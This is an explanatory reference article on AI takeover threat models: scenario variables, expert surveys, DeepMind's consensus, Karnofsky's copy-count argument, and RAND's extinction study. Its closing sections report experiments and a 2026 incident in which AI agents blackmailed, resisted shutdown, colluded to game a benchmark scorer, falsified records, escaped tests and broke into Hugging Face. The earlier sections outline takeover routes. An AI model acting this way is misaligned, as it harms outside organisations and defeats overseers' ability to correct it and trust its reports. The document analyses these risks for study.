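It is harder to judge whether these pressures would outweigh the danger, and two historical comparisons suggest opposite answers. Countries built nuclear weapons but did not use them in every war where they might have helped. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that a slow catastrophe of unprecedented size should attract unprecedented support for preventing it. Carlsmith offers climate change as a more worrying precedent. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and broadly agreed on the problem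 in the 1980s, but it kept getting worse.

The better comparison depends on who suffers from a failure and how soon. A developer has good reason to be careful if its own rogue system would ruin it within a week, but climate change is the closer match if the damage builds up over decades and falls on everyone. In one respect, this makes the story of measurable goals easier to believe than the production web, because people in the production web must tolerate much more obvious harm.

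It is similarly unclear how capable a system must be to win from a weak position. Economic reasoning suggests it would need a substantial share of the world's wealth, weapons or computing power, since everyone else would oppose it. History suggests it could start with less. Hitler controlled almost nothing in 1920 and much of Europe twenty years later, and the follow-up estimates that Cyrus the Great once ruled just under half of humanity. The post infers that ruling everyone might not take vastly more ability than that. This inference is weak, because the people a conqueror has not yet reached may be the hardest to conquer, and both men relied on huge numbers of willing human followers.

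### Why moderate hackability may be the worst kind

If small fixes can correct misalignment even in very powerful systems, things go well. If small fixes hardly work, early systems cause obvious accidents, and people may stop before they build anything more dangerous. Clarke and Martin think the most dangerous case lies in between, where fixes work on weak systems and fail on strong ones. People then have good reason to trust AI systems until the fixes stop working.

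A calculation with invented values shows the pattern:

| Hackability | Chance that people keep deploying stronger systems | Chance of disaster if they do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 1% | About 1% |
| Moderate | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Low | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |

The low risk in the last row depends on people heeding the accidents. If competitive pressure raised the 15% to 80%, the overall risk would be 72%, and low hackability would be by far the worst case. The influence-seekers story is set in a world like that.

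Low hackability also leads to warnings only if developers deploy systems that are still too naive to hide their faults. If the factory and its auditors planned far ahead from the start, they would not risk discovery by colluding over one quarter's figures.

In 2021 Clarke and Martin thought there was a strong case that, without a breakthrough, outer misalignment would be moderately hackable. They were less sure about inner misalignment, because nobody knew how common it would be or how capable a system had to be to conceal it.

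### New scenarios from the same variables

The follow-up also produced new scenarios by changing one or more of the assumptions. The simplest change is to lower the ability needed for a takeover. A system no more intelligent overall than its rivals might then take over through exceptional skill in one area, such as manipulation or hacking, if society had a weakness that this skill could exploit.

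Compounding Disasters combines intense competitive pressure, poor decisions and very low hackability. An AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, public trust collapses, and autonomous weapons attack cities before people destroy the weapons. Each disaster leaves society less able to handle the next, until AI systems can take over without being especially capable. The damage outweighs what people learn from these accidents, although such accidents are usually expected to help by serving as warnings. The post is not quite consistent about hackability, since it also allows that fixes might have worked if anyone had been able to try them.

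In Automated War, military competition matters more than economic competition. Countries hand their drones, weapons factories and surveillance to AI systems that represent their operators' goals well. But the systems are bad at predicting one another and at estimating their own chances of winning. They enter arms races and commit themselves in advance to wars that their operators can't call off. This may not count as a takeover by Clarke and Martin's definition, because each system started with goals that its operators endorsed.

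Failed Production Web makes a similar change to Critch's story. The automated companies keep trying to defraud one another and eventually fight, and people die as a side effect. Automated War and Failed Production Web both depend on how AI systems treat each other, a variable that Clarke and Martin had listed but mostly set aside.

### Which scenarios did researchers expect?

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents were to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had caused it.

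Clarke and Martin later quoted these average answers from a preprint of the full results:

| Scenario | Mean share |
|---|---|
| Sudden superintelligence | 16% |
| Influence-seekers (Christiano's second part) | 16% |
| Measurable goals (Christiano's first part) | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Other causes | 25% |

These shares come from a question that assumes AI has already caused a catastrophe. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing one, and gave sudden superintelligence a 16% share, would put the overall chance of that scenario at 1.6%.

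The published summary doesn't quite match the table. It gives an average of 15% to 18% for each of the five scenarios, so war and misuse would total at least 30%. Respondents were asked to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, so the averages may come from different groups of people.

Respondents also disagreed a lot, even though the averages were similar across scenarios. For every scenario, at least one person gave a share of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at most 10% to three or more scenarios. The middle half of answers for a sudden superintelligence ranged from 5% to 20%. Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

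Most respondents (69%) had also lowered their probability for the sudden superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They may have come to find its premises less plausible, or to expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

The sample can't show what AI researchers in general think. Everyone in it worked on AI safety or governance, and 44% of those invited didn't answer. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the full results, reports that people were slightly inclined to worry about their own subject. Policy researchers gave more weight to war and misuse, and technical researchers to failures of optimisation. A different mix of policy and technical researchers could therefore have changed the averages.

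The scenarios also overlapped, and the definition of a catastrophe was very broad. One reader noticed that the definition seemed to cover a nuclear war that well-behaved AI could have prevented if someone had built it in time. Clarke and his colleagues agreed that the instructions should have been clearer. The survey predates the production web and the colluding factory, so some of the "other" share could belong to scenarios like those.

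Later evidence is patchy. People interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) most often described existential disaster as a takeover by unaligned AI, though some rejected the assumptions behind this scenario and others stressed instability, inequality or gradual disempowerment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes a lack of data on which scenarios AI experts find most plausible, and finds that many of these experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

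Industry leaders give a different answer. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all of them say in private that the AI risk that worries them most is a killer pathogen, which a malicious person might create with AI's help. The 2020 survey would count that as misuse. But the leaders were answering a different question, since their biggest worry about AI need not be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

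### DeepMind's two questions

In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), Kenton, Shah, Lindner and other safety researchers at DeepMind look for common ground among ten threat models. They ask what goes wrong technically and how that leads to catastrophe.

They consider two technical causes. In specification gaming, the developers give bad feedback on some training examples, as when Magma's evaluators reward a flattering answer over an honest one. In goal misgeneralisation, the system competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. For example, a delivery robot might train only in towns where every depot has a green door. It could earn perfect scores and then, in a new town, drive skilfully to the nearest green door even if it isn't a depot's.

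The scenarios also differ in how catastrophe happens. A misaligned system can seek power, or people can come to depend on many systems whose complicated interactions they can't easily stop.

| Route | Mainly specification gaming | Both causes | Mainly goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system seeks power | Cohen and colleagues | Carlsmith, Christiano (influence-seekers), Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
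| Many systems interact | Christiano (measurable goals), Critch | None found | None found |

Some of these are arguments rather than stories. Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced system trained on rewards would probably seize control of the reward signal. Soares expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. Evan Hubinger asks whether training would favour deceptive systems over honest ones that behave identically.

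Half of the threat models are in the same cell, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that alignment researchers agree more than their arguments suggest. Part of this agreement may come from the definitions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, applied strictly, their definitions count a failure as specification gaming if even one example in an enormous training set was misjudged, whether or not that example made a difference. They also say they had done little analysis of interactions among many systems, so the two empty cells could be places people hadn't looked much.

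The DeepMind group then agreed on the likeliest course of events if misaligned AI does cause an existential catastrophe:

1. Developers scale up models like those of 2022 and refine them with human feedback. They need few further fundamental innovations to reach AGI.
2. Through a mix of both technical causes, with somewhat more goal misgeneralisation, a model starts choosing plans by their consequences and judging those consequences by a goal nobody intended.
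3. The model seeks power and hides its goal, so its developers don't catch it. Understanding its inner workings is too hard.
4. Important people fail to understand the warning shots and respond inadequately.

The group considered Cotra's story of Alex the closest existing match. Its consensus does not address how likely such a catastrophe is, and it leaves out disasters caused mainly by poor decisions about how to use AI.

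One reader objected that the consensus contains unnecessary steps, because human feedback already rewards answers that fool the evaluators. AI systems could therefore end up deceiving people without any secret plan, which would lead more directly to Christiano's world of measurable goals. One of the DeepMind researchers, speaking for himself, put the odds at perhaps 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. He also thought this detail was useful because if a system knows that it is deceiving people, researchers might find a way to extract that knowledge.

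The dispute affects which safety research to pursue, because a method that looks for plans to deceive could miss a system that had only learned misleading habits. One member of the group later reaffirmed the consensus but remained uncertain whether language models would become goal-directed enough to deceive people in the way it describes. Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he expects people to see problems coming. He still sees some risk when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over. His view is compatible with the consensus, which describes how things would probably go wrong if they did.

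### Placing the 2025 works

The three most prominent works of 2025 appeared after both comparisons. The placements in this table are this reference's own classification.

| Variable | Sable | *AI 2027*, race ending | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Gradual until Sable has won, then sudden | Very fast, but by extending existing trends | Gradual |
| Number of systems | One, in many copies | Two leading systems that build a joint successor | Many |
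| Misalignment | Inner | Mostly inner | None needed |
| Crucial decisions | Galvanic trains Sable and sells its services | A committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | Countless small ones |
| Competitive pressure | Moderate | Very strong | Very strong |
| Ability needed to take over | High, as Sable starts with little | Lower, as officials hand over power | None |
| Hackability | Hardly tested, as Sable behaves well | Moderate, as quick fixes remove the warning signs | Does not apply |

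*AI 2027* is the hardest scenario to classify as fast or slow. Clarke and Martin call a scenario fast if capabilities jump well beyond what past progress would suggest. Kokotajlo and his colleagues extrapolated from past trends and still arrived at a system that makes research about 50 times faster within two years. People have some time to respond, as in a slow scenario, but only months.

The race ending also assumes both intense competition and vastly superhuman systems, the demanding assumptions of the two kinds of story. This is consistent with Clarke and Martin's finding, which is about the minimum a story must assume. Agent-5 could probably have won with less ability, because officials trusted it and the military was already building AI-run forces.

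Sable fits the single-system category but not the usual order of events. In Clarke and Martin's account of the sudden superintelligence, the takeover becomes irreversible once the system has gone through an intelligence explosion. Sable's takeover becomes irreversible before Sable improves itself, so calling the whole story "fast" or "slow" would be misleading.

*Gradual Disempowerment* fits Clarke and Martin's scheme least well. The scheme distinguishes scenarios by the kind of misalignment the systems have, but Kulveit and his colleagues describe a process that could continue even if the systems had none. Repairing individual systems might not slow that process, so hackability has no clear meaning there. A more useful variable would be how much companies and governments still need people.

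The 2021 variables also don't cover where developers use their systems. In most of the slow stories, AI spreads through the economy, and the public sees at least some of the accidents. In *AI 2027*, the most dangerous systems stay inside a company, so outsiders may never see a warning shot.

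## What would AI systems need in order to overpower humanity?

The takeover scenarios that Clarke and Martin compare differ in how much ability AI systems need, from none at all to enough to win starting from almost nothing. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that even systems about as capable as people could win if there were enough of them and they worked together.

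He uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside why they would want to, and assumes that people keep building systems that coordinate against humanity.

### Three hundred million copies

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can afford to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky estimated how many, using figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second:

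10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training took 100 days, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

Several of the estimate's inputs look different now. Karnofsky assumed that the system would arrive around 2036, and noted that a later date would make the number of copies larger. Some newer scenarios have it arriving much earlier, presumably after less training. If training took 10²⁸ calculations and each copy still needed the same computing power to run, the estimate would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million.

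The amount of computing power needed to run the AI systems is also uncertain. Karnofsky's figure was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and models that reason at length before answering use much more computing power on each hard problem. If expert work took 100 times as much computing power as he assumed, the number would again fall to 3 million.

Other factors raise the number. AI algorithms keep becoming more efficient, so a company could soon run more copies on the same machines. Companies also own more hardware than a single training run uses, since they need computers for experiments too.

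Later scenarios mostly assume fewer copies. In *AI 2027*, the 300,000 fast-thinking copies of Agent-4 are roughly equivalent to 15 million people working at normal speed. *Catastrophe through Chaos*, written in early 2025 by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, assumes that AI companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028.

Even 3 million skilled copies would be more than ten times Google's workforce in 2022. But they would be far fewer than the human population, so Karnofsky's argument would then depend much more on how fast their numbers could grow.

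### From numbers to control

Karnofsky expects the AI copies to multiply by doing well-paid work, renting more computers with the money, and finding ways to run more copies on each computer. He thinks there could soon be billions of them, with an economy of their own at least as big as the human one.

Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to switch off the computers makes a takeover harder. He doesn't find this very comforting, because AI systems would mostly behave well until they had some property where they could operate safely. Human allies might hold the property for them, or the systems might secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do their jobs. Once the systems could defend themselves, people might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

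He compares this to a revolution. Rebels usually avoid isolated, hopeless attacks, but when they see a chance to win together, a country can go from peace to fighting quite quickly. There might be warning signs, but people might not have time to act on them.

A common objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so their systems would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the systems sided with one another against people. That is true, but he assumes the systems would coordinate and says little about how. Systems with different goals might gain more by exposing a plot than by joining it. In the AI Futures Project's story of competing systems, for example, an AI called Elara-3 correctly accuses another called Agent-4. If half of all AI systems helped people, a large AI population could make a takeover harder.

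Running only a few human-level systems wouldn't remove the danger either, because an escaped system would have plenty of computers to copy itself onto. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman's description of this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A lone system would face less competition for computers, but it would also start with very little.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

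*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, examines whether AI could cause human extinction, a harder task than takeover. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. As he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

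They asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation didn't count, because some people would survive. The team examined three threats:

| Threat | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | It would be cataclysmic, but the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with it |
| Pathogens | The team could not determine whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out |
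| Geoengineering | Deliberately heating the planet with very potent greenhouse gases could cause extinction, but it is unclear what AI would contribute |

People are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Survivors would also isolate themselves, so an AI system would have to find a way to reach them.

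The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling geoengineering a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of the hypothesis. The report also accepts that an attacker could combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The team concluded that an AI system would need all of the following to cause extinction:

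1. The objective of causing it.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development because he doesn't think people should give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That judgement depends on how large the benefits are, which is a separate question from whether an AI system could kill everyone.

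### Control takes less than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, objected in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It gave the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population.

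The example shows that people may surrender long before they lose the physical ability to resist. But it is a poor measure of how much force a takeover would require, because the German army had already invaded and could threaten other cities. An AI system would need an equally believable threat.

One reader complained that the Observatory had changed the subject, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and asked for a concrete method that RAND had missed. The Observatory had argued that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods, which is reasonable but gives an analyst nothing to check. Its better argument is that an AI system in control could wait to decide whether to keep people alive, and they could do little about it.

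RAND's four requirements change considerably if the outcome is a takeover:

| Requirement | For extinction | For a takeover that leaves people alive |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Killing everyone | Almost any goal that control would serve |
| Physical systems | Enough to reach every community | Enough to defeat or deter organised resistance |
| Persuasion and concealment | Until it is too late to stop the killing | Until people can no longer regain control, or not at all if they hand it over |
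| Operating without people | Necessary | Unnecessary while people keep working |

RAND's results are therefore a good reason to doubt that extinction would be easy, but they give little reassurance about takeover.

### Where a catastrophe could stop

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also treat these outcomes separately. They distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and ask what would have to fail before each one could happen. In their illustrative path to a sudden catastrophe:

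1. An AI system, or people using one, starts something hazardous.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The damage reaches the scale of a whole civilisation.
6. People fail to preserve or restore what they need for a viable future.

A takeover could begin with misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, a careless organisation or competition to deploy risky systems. The barriers to it include alignment, testing, containment, government, emergency intervention and recovery. Evidence that one barrier could fail is not evidence that the rest would. For example, engineers might still be able to restart a power grid after a successful cyberattack.

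Permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster, as Kulveit and his colleagues also argue. But handing decisions to AI systems does not by itself make disempowerment permanent, because people may still have a realistic way to take those decisions back.

Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction, and they reject a universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and so on. Such a formula would give a score of zero to a system with no autonomy, even if a terrorist could use it to do great harm. They do write the "capability-control gap" as a subtraction:

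gap = what AI systems can do − people's capacity to control them

However, nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so the gap is only a way of organising questions. A growing gap may be safe if the initial margin was large, and a constant gap may already be dangerous.

Their analysis is mainly useful for showing which arguments are missing. Karnofsky gives a fairly detailed account of why people might fail to intervene, but doesn't try to show that nobody would survive. The RAND team concentrated on survival and didn't ask how likely an AI system was to get far enough to threaten it.

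### Power stations, chip factories and robots

AI systems run on computers that people build, power, cool and repair, and that eventually need new chips. Making chips takes factories, mines and specialised equipment, some of which comes from very few suppliers. *Catastrophe through Chaos* notes that the Netherlands has some leverage over AI because chipmakers depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

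An AI system that killed everyone too early would therefore probably destroy itself. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. If the system kept the power on but couldn't make chips, and 10% of its remaining chips failed each year, it would have about 59% of them after five years and 35% after ten. Without maintenance crews, the electricity might fail much sooner than the chips.

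Needing human workers limits when a system could do without people, but it may not prevent a takeover. A system could keep people working through pay, threats or deception while it built robots to replace them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 kills people only after it has a large robot economy. Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, releases a pandemic at an earlier stage, but the pandemic doesn't kill everyone at once.

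The constraint would weaken as robots became more common. RAND researchers warn in a separate paper that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. They also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and think existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly. *Catastrophe through Chaos* assumes that robotics removes any meaningful physical limit on AI by 2029. If that took until 2045 instead, AI systems would need people for sixteen more years.

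People could also remove much of the constraint by giving AI systems control over physical equipment before any conflict begins. Another RAND report considers AI control over robots, drones, and water and power supplies. If a company has already put an AI system in charge of a power station, the system doesn't have to break in. Karnofsky expects people to hand over most of this control themselves because it is profitable.

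But an AI system could gain control years before it could do without people. An AI-run power station may still need human electricians, who could refuse to repair it. The AI system could respond by cutting off their city's electricity, so each side would have some power over the other. Once robots could do the repairs, people would be in a much worse position, because they would still need the electricity but the system would no longer need the electricians. Kulveit and his colleagues describe a similar loss of leverage among workers and soldiers.

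Safeguards could therefore keep AI systems dependent on people, as well as limit what they can access. For example, a government might let AI systems schedule a power station's output but require people to operate its physical switches and keep the skills to run it by hand. This would cost money every year, and competitors without such a rule might have cheaper electricity.

### How much of the world does a system need?

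Karnofsky's argument fits the economic view that an AI system would need a large share of the world's resources. In his scenario, AI systems win because they come to outnumber people and have more resources, not because they find a brilliant trick.

The examples of Cyrus and Hitler suggest that a conqueror can start with much less. But by the time they won their greatest victories, they had armies and the resources of whole countries, gained from followers and earlier conquests.

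The two views are compatible, because the historical examples are about how little a conqueror may need at the start, while the economic argument is about how much he needs for the final conflict. A system that began with 0.01% of the world's resources and doubled its share every year would have about 10% after ten years. Its chances of winning would depend largely on whether anyone noticed and stopped it in time.

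History probably makes takeover look easier than it is, because the few conquerors who succeeded are better known than the many who failed early. Those who succeeded also depended on human followers, who could desert them. An AI system could instead use copies of itself, which might be more loyal. But because the copies would be so similar, a method that helped humans detect one copy working against them might detect them all.

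The economic argument probably underestimates how divided the opposition could be. An AI system with 10% of the world's resources would have little chance against everyone else acting together, but it might have a good chance if a third of the world's governments depended on its services and another third hoped to use it against their rivals. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 benefits from similar divisions.

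### Careless opponents

The less competently people respond to an AI system, the less capable it has to be to overpower them. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that writers have neglected the possibility of an incompetent response. Many existing scenarios are written as if to persuade someone who thinks sensible people could stop a takeover, so they need a brilliant AI system, even though real people might be far from sensible.

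The post imagines systems slightly better than people at relevant work, but unable to improve themselves rapidly. They have recognisably bad goals and pursue dangerous projects more or less openly. Some people help because they find it exciting or profitable. Others raise the alarm but have no authority to act, and the people who do are busy or believe the danger is exaggerated. A government might order a company to turn off its safety measures, or a company might refuse to use a safety measure because it raises costs by 2%.

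As evidence, the post lists several embarrassing mistakes. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of a reward during training, so a model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. Staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting messages.

Even careful detection would be of little use if nobody acted on it. Suppose an AI system's takeover plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and people have a 50% chance of noticing each one. If they stop 90% of what they notice, each step has a 55% chance of succeeding, and the whole plan has about a 0.3% chance. If they stop only 10% of what they notice, an equally capable system has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step and about a 60% chance overall.

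The real mistakes are good evidence that experts can be careless with AI systems. They are weaker evidence that governments would ignore an AI system working openly on a biological weapon, because people noticed the mistakes and stopped them. One commenter pointed out that existing scenarios already assume a lot of incompetence, and that Kokotajlo doesn't consider the American government in *AI 2027* competent. Another thought that people disagree about how hard alignment is largely because they disagree about competence, since optimists tend to describe what people could do, while pessimists tend to describe what they think people will do.

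*Catastrophe through Chaos* describes a scenario that requires less foolishness than the low-competence scenarios and, unlike them, includes a rapid move towards superintelligence. At least three AI developers are within six months of one another, governments are unprepared, and everyone has to make decisions quickly with poor information. Each decision makes sense given the pressures on the person making it. The resulting catastrophe could be an AI takeover, a war, deliberate misuse, or a seizure of power by a company or country.

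The most serious objection to the low-competence argument is that careless societies may also be bad at keeping AI development going. A commenter imagined AI systems filling the internet with scams, viruses and faulty code until it was almost unusable. Research papers would become unreliable, errors might get into chip designs, and companies would mostly stop making chips. Many people could suffer, but AI progress would stall before any system could take over.

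The outcome would then depend on which failed first, people's control over AI systems or the industries those systems need. If AI systems could already maintain power stations and make chips, the chaos might weaken people without doing the systems much harm.

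## Have the warning signs appeared, and how have people responded?

People can already check for the early stages of most gradual takeover scenarios, in which AI systems misbehave in small ways, developers fix each fault as it appears, and companies keep using the systems because they are useful. Christiano's colluding factory and Critch's production web both start roughly like this.

By late 2026 all of this had happened. It supports the scenarios less than it seems to, because aircraft and medicines have also gone through faults, repairs and continued use without ending in disaster. For example, suppose a serious incident by 2026 was 90% likely in a world heading for a takeover and 60% likely in a world where repairs keep working. Seeing such an incident would multiply the odds of the first world by only 1.5. Better evidence would come from whether the repairs last, whether the systems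 hide what they do, and whether people slow down when that means giving something up.

### Nuclear weapons and climate change

Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent for that last question, because no government has used them in war since 1945, but climate change is a discouraging one.

AI would resemble nuclear weapons if a smaller version of the disaster had already happened, the harm quickly followed the decision that caused it, and decision-makers were sure in advance that the result would be catastrophic. It would resemble climate change if profits came long before the damage and most of the damage fell on people who hadn't profited. Carlsmith, who made the climate comparison, pointed out that harm from AI might be more sudden and easier to trace than harm from carbon emissions. If so, a warning about AI should be harder to ignore.

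### What the experiments found

Until 2026, much of the evidence on misbehaviour came from experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one test, the model read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

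The set-up was artificial. The researchers deliberately left the model few other options and put the affair and the threat of replacement close together in a small set of messages. They acknowledged this and said they knew of no similar case in real use. In another version, they asked the model to consider whether it was in a test. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested, so artificial tests might make a model look safer than it is. However, the researchers didn't assign runs to these two groups at random, and whatever led the model to call a situation real might also have made blackmail more likely.

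In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models some easy maths problems, warned them that the computer would shut down partway through, and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then changed the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the model was trying to finish its task, not to survive. That is reassuring about its motives, but such a system could still resist shutdown if people gave it unclear instructions.

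In the third experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train misbehaviour out of o3 by teaching it to reason about rules against covert actions, such as withholding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025) report in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and it acted covertly more often when the researchers made it less aware of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising tests, a kind of ambiguity Cotra had predicted in 2022.

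### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 something similar happened without anyone designing it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents must break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees, one of them Ajeya Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

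OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages for one another. They began by asking for help with their tasks, and soon divided up the work of cheating on the benchmark. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

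About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90% joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group.

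Some agents refused to take part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called it "clearly unethical." Others argued against particular tactics, and a few took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

### What the agents appeared to want

METR found that, within hours, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. But they had read about ExploitGym and believed that its automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues. The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

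OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. But it agrees that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer, so METR's explanation fits the attack itself better. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of it didn't check how they had obtained the answer, so this work didn't improve their scores.

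The agents' interest in the scorer led some of them to tamper with evidence. At least 20% of the agents METR studied considered altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records. The falsifications METR found were small tests. In every case it saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people, but the investigators were reading the same transcripts.

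These findings have limits. METR had so much material that it had to use AI systems, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis. More extensive falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

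### The repair that lasted a day

The signs had been visible for weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

- 12 May: During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- Late May: A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission.
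- 27 June: A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents are using the board. The staff on call advise that OpenAI doesn't need to stop the run.
- 4 July: The agents' activity overwhelms an internal service, which stops working.
- 5–6 July: OpenAI blocks the routes it knows about. The repair also leads to the deletion of the messages.
- 7 July: The tests resume.
- 8 July: Agents find another way to leave messages and regain access to the internet.
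- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face.
- 19 July: OpenAI notices suspicious activity. By then, agents have administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

The people in charge of the July repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, so they treated a problem with the agents' behaviour as a security fault in one service. Their first fix lasted about a day. In Clarke and Martin's terms, this episode was a test of hackability.

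OpenAI found afterwards that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. It also built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise the computers around it, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. These findings suggest that much of the problem was fixable.

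A hundredfold reduction in the number of agents that would break out of their test environment may still not be enough if agents can share what they learn. If 2% of 10,000 agents would break out, the reduction would bring the number down from 200 to two. But if one of those two told the others how to do it, the number could quickly rise again. In July, the main message board began with a single agent asking for help.

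### Other incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Some of the break-ins happened as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, had affected outsiders, and Anthropic too had taken months to disclose this.

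Several organisations have tried to count such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. California's attorney general has referred to 80 at OpenAI alone. These counts use different definitions and partly reflect how hard people have looked, so they don't show how fast the problem is growing.

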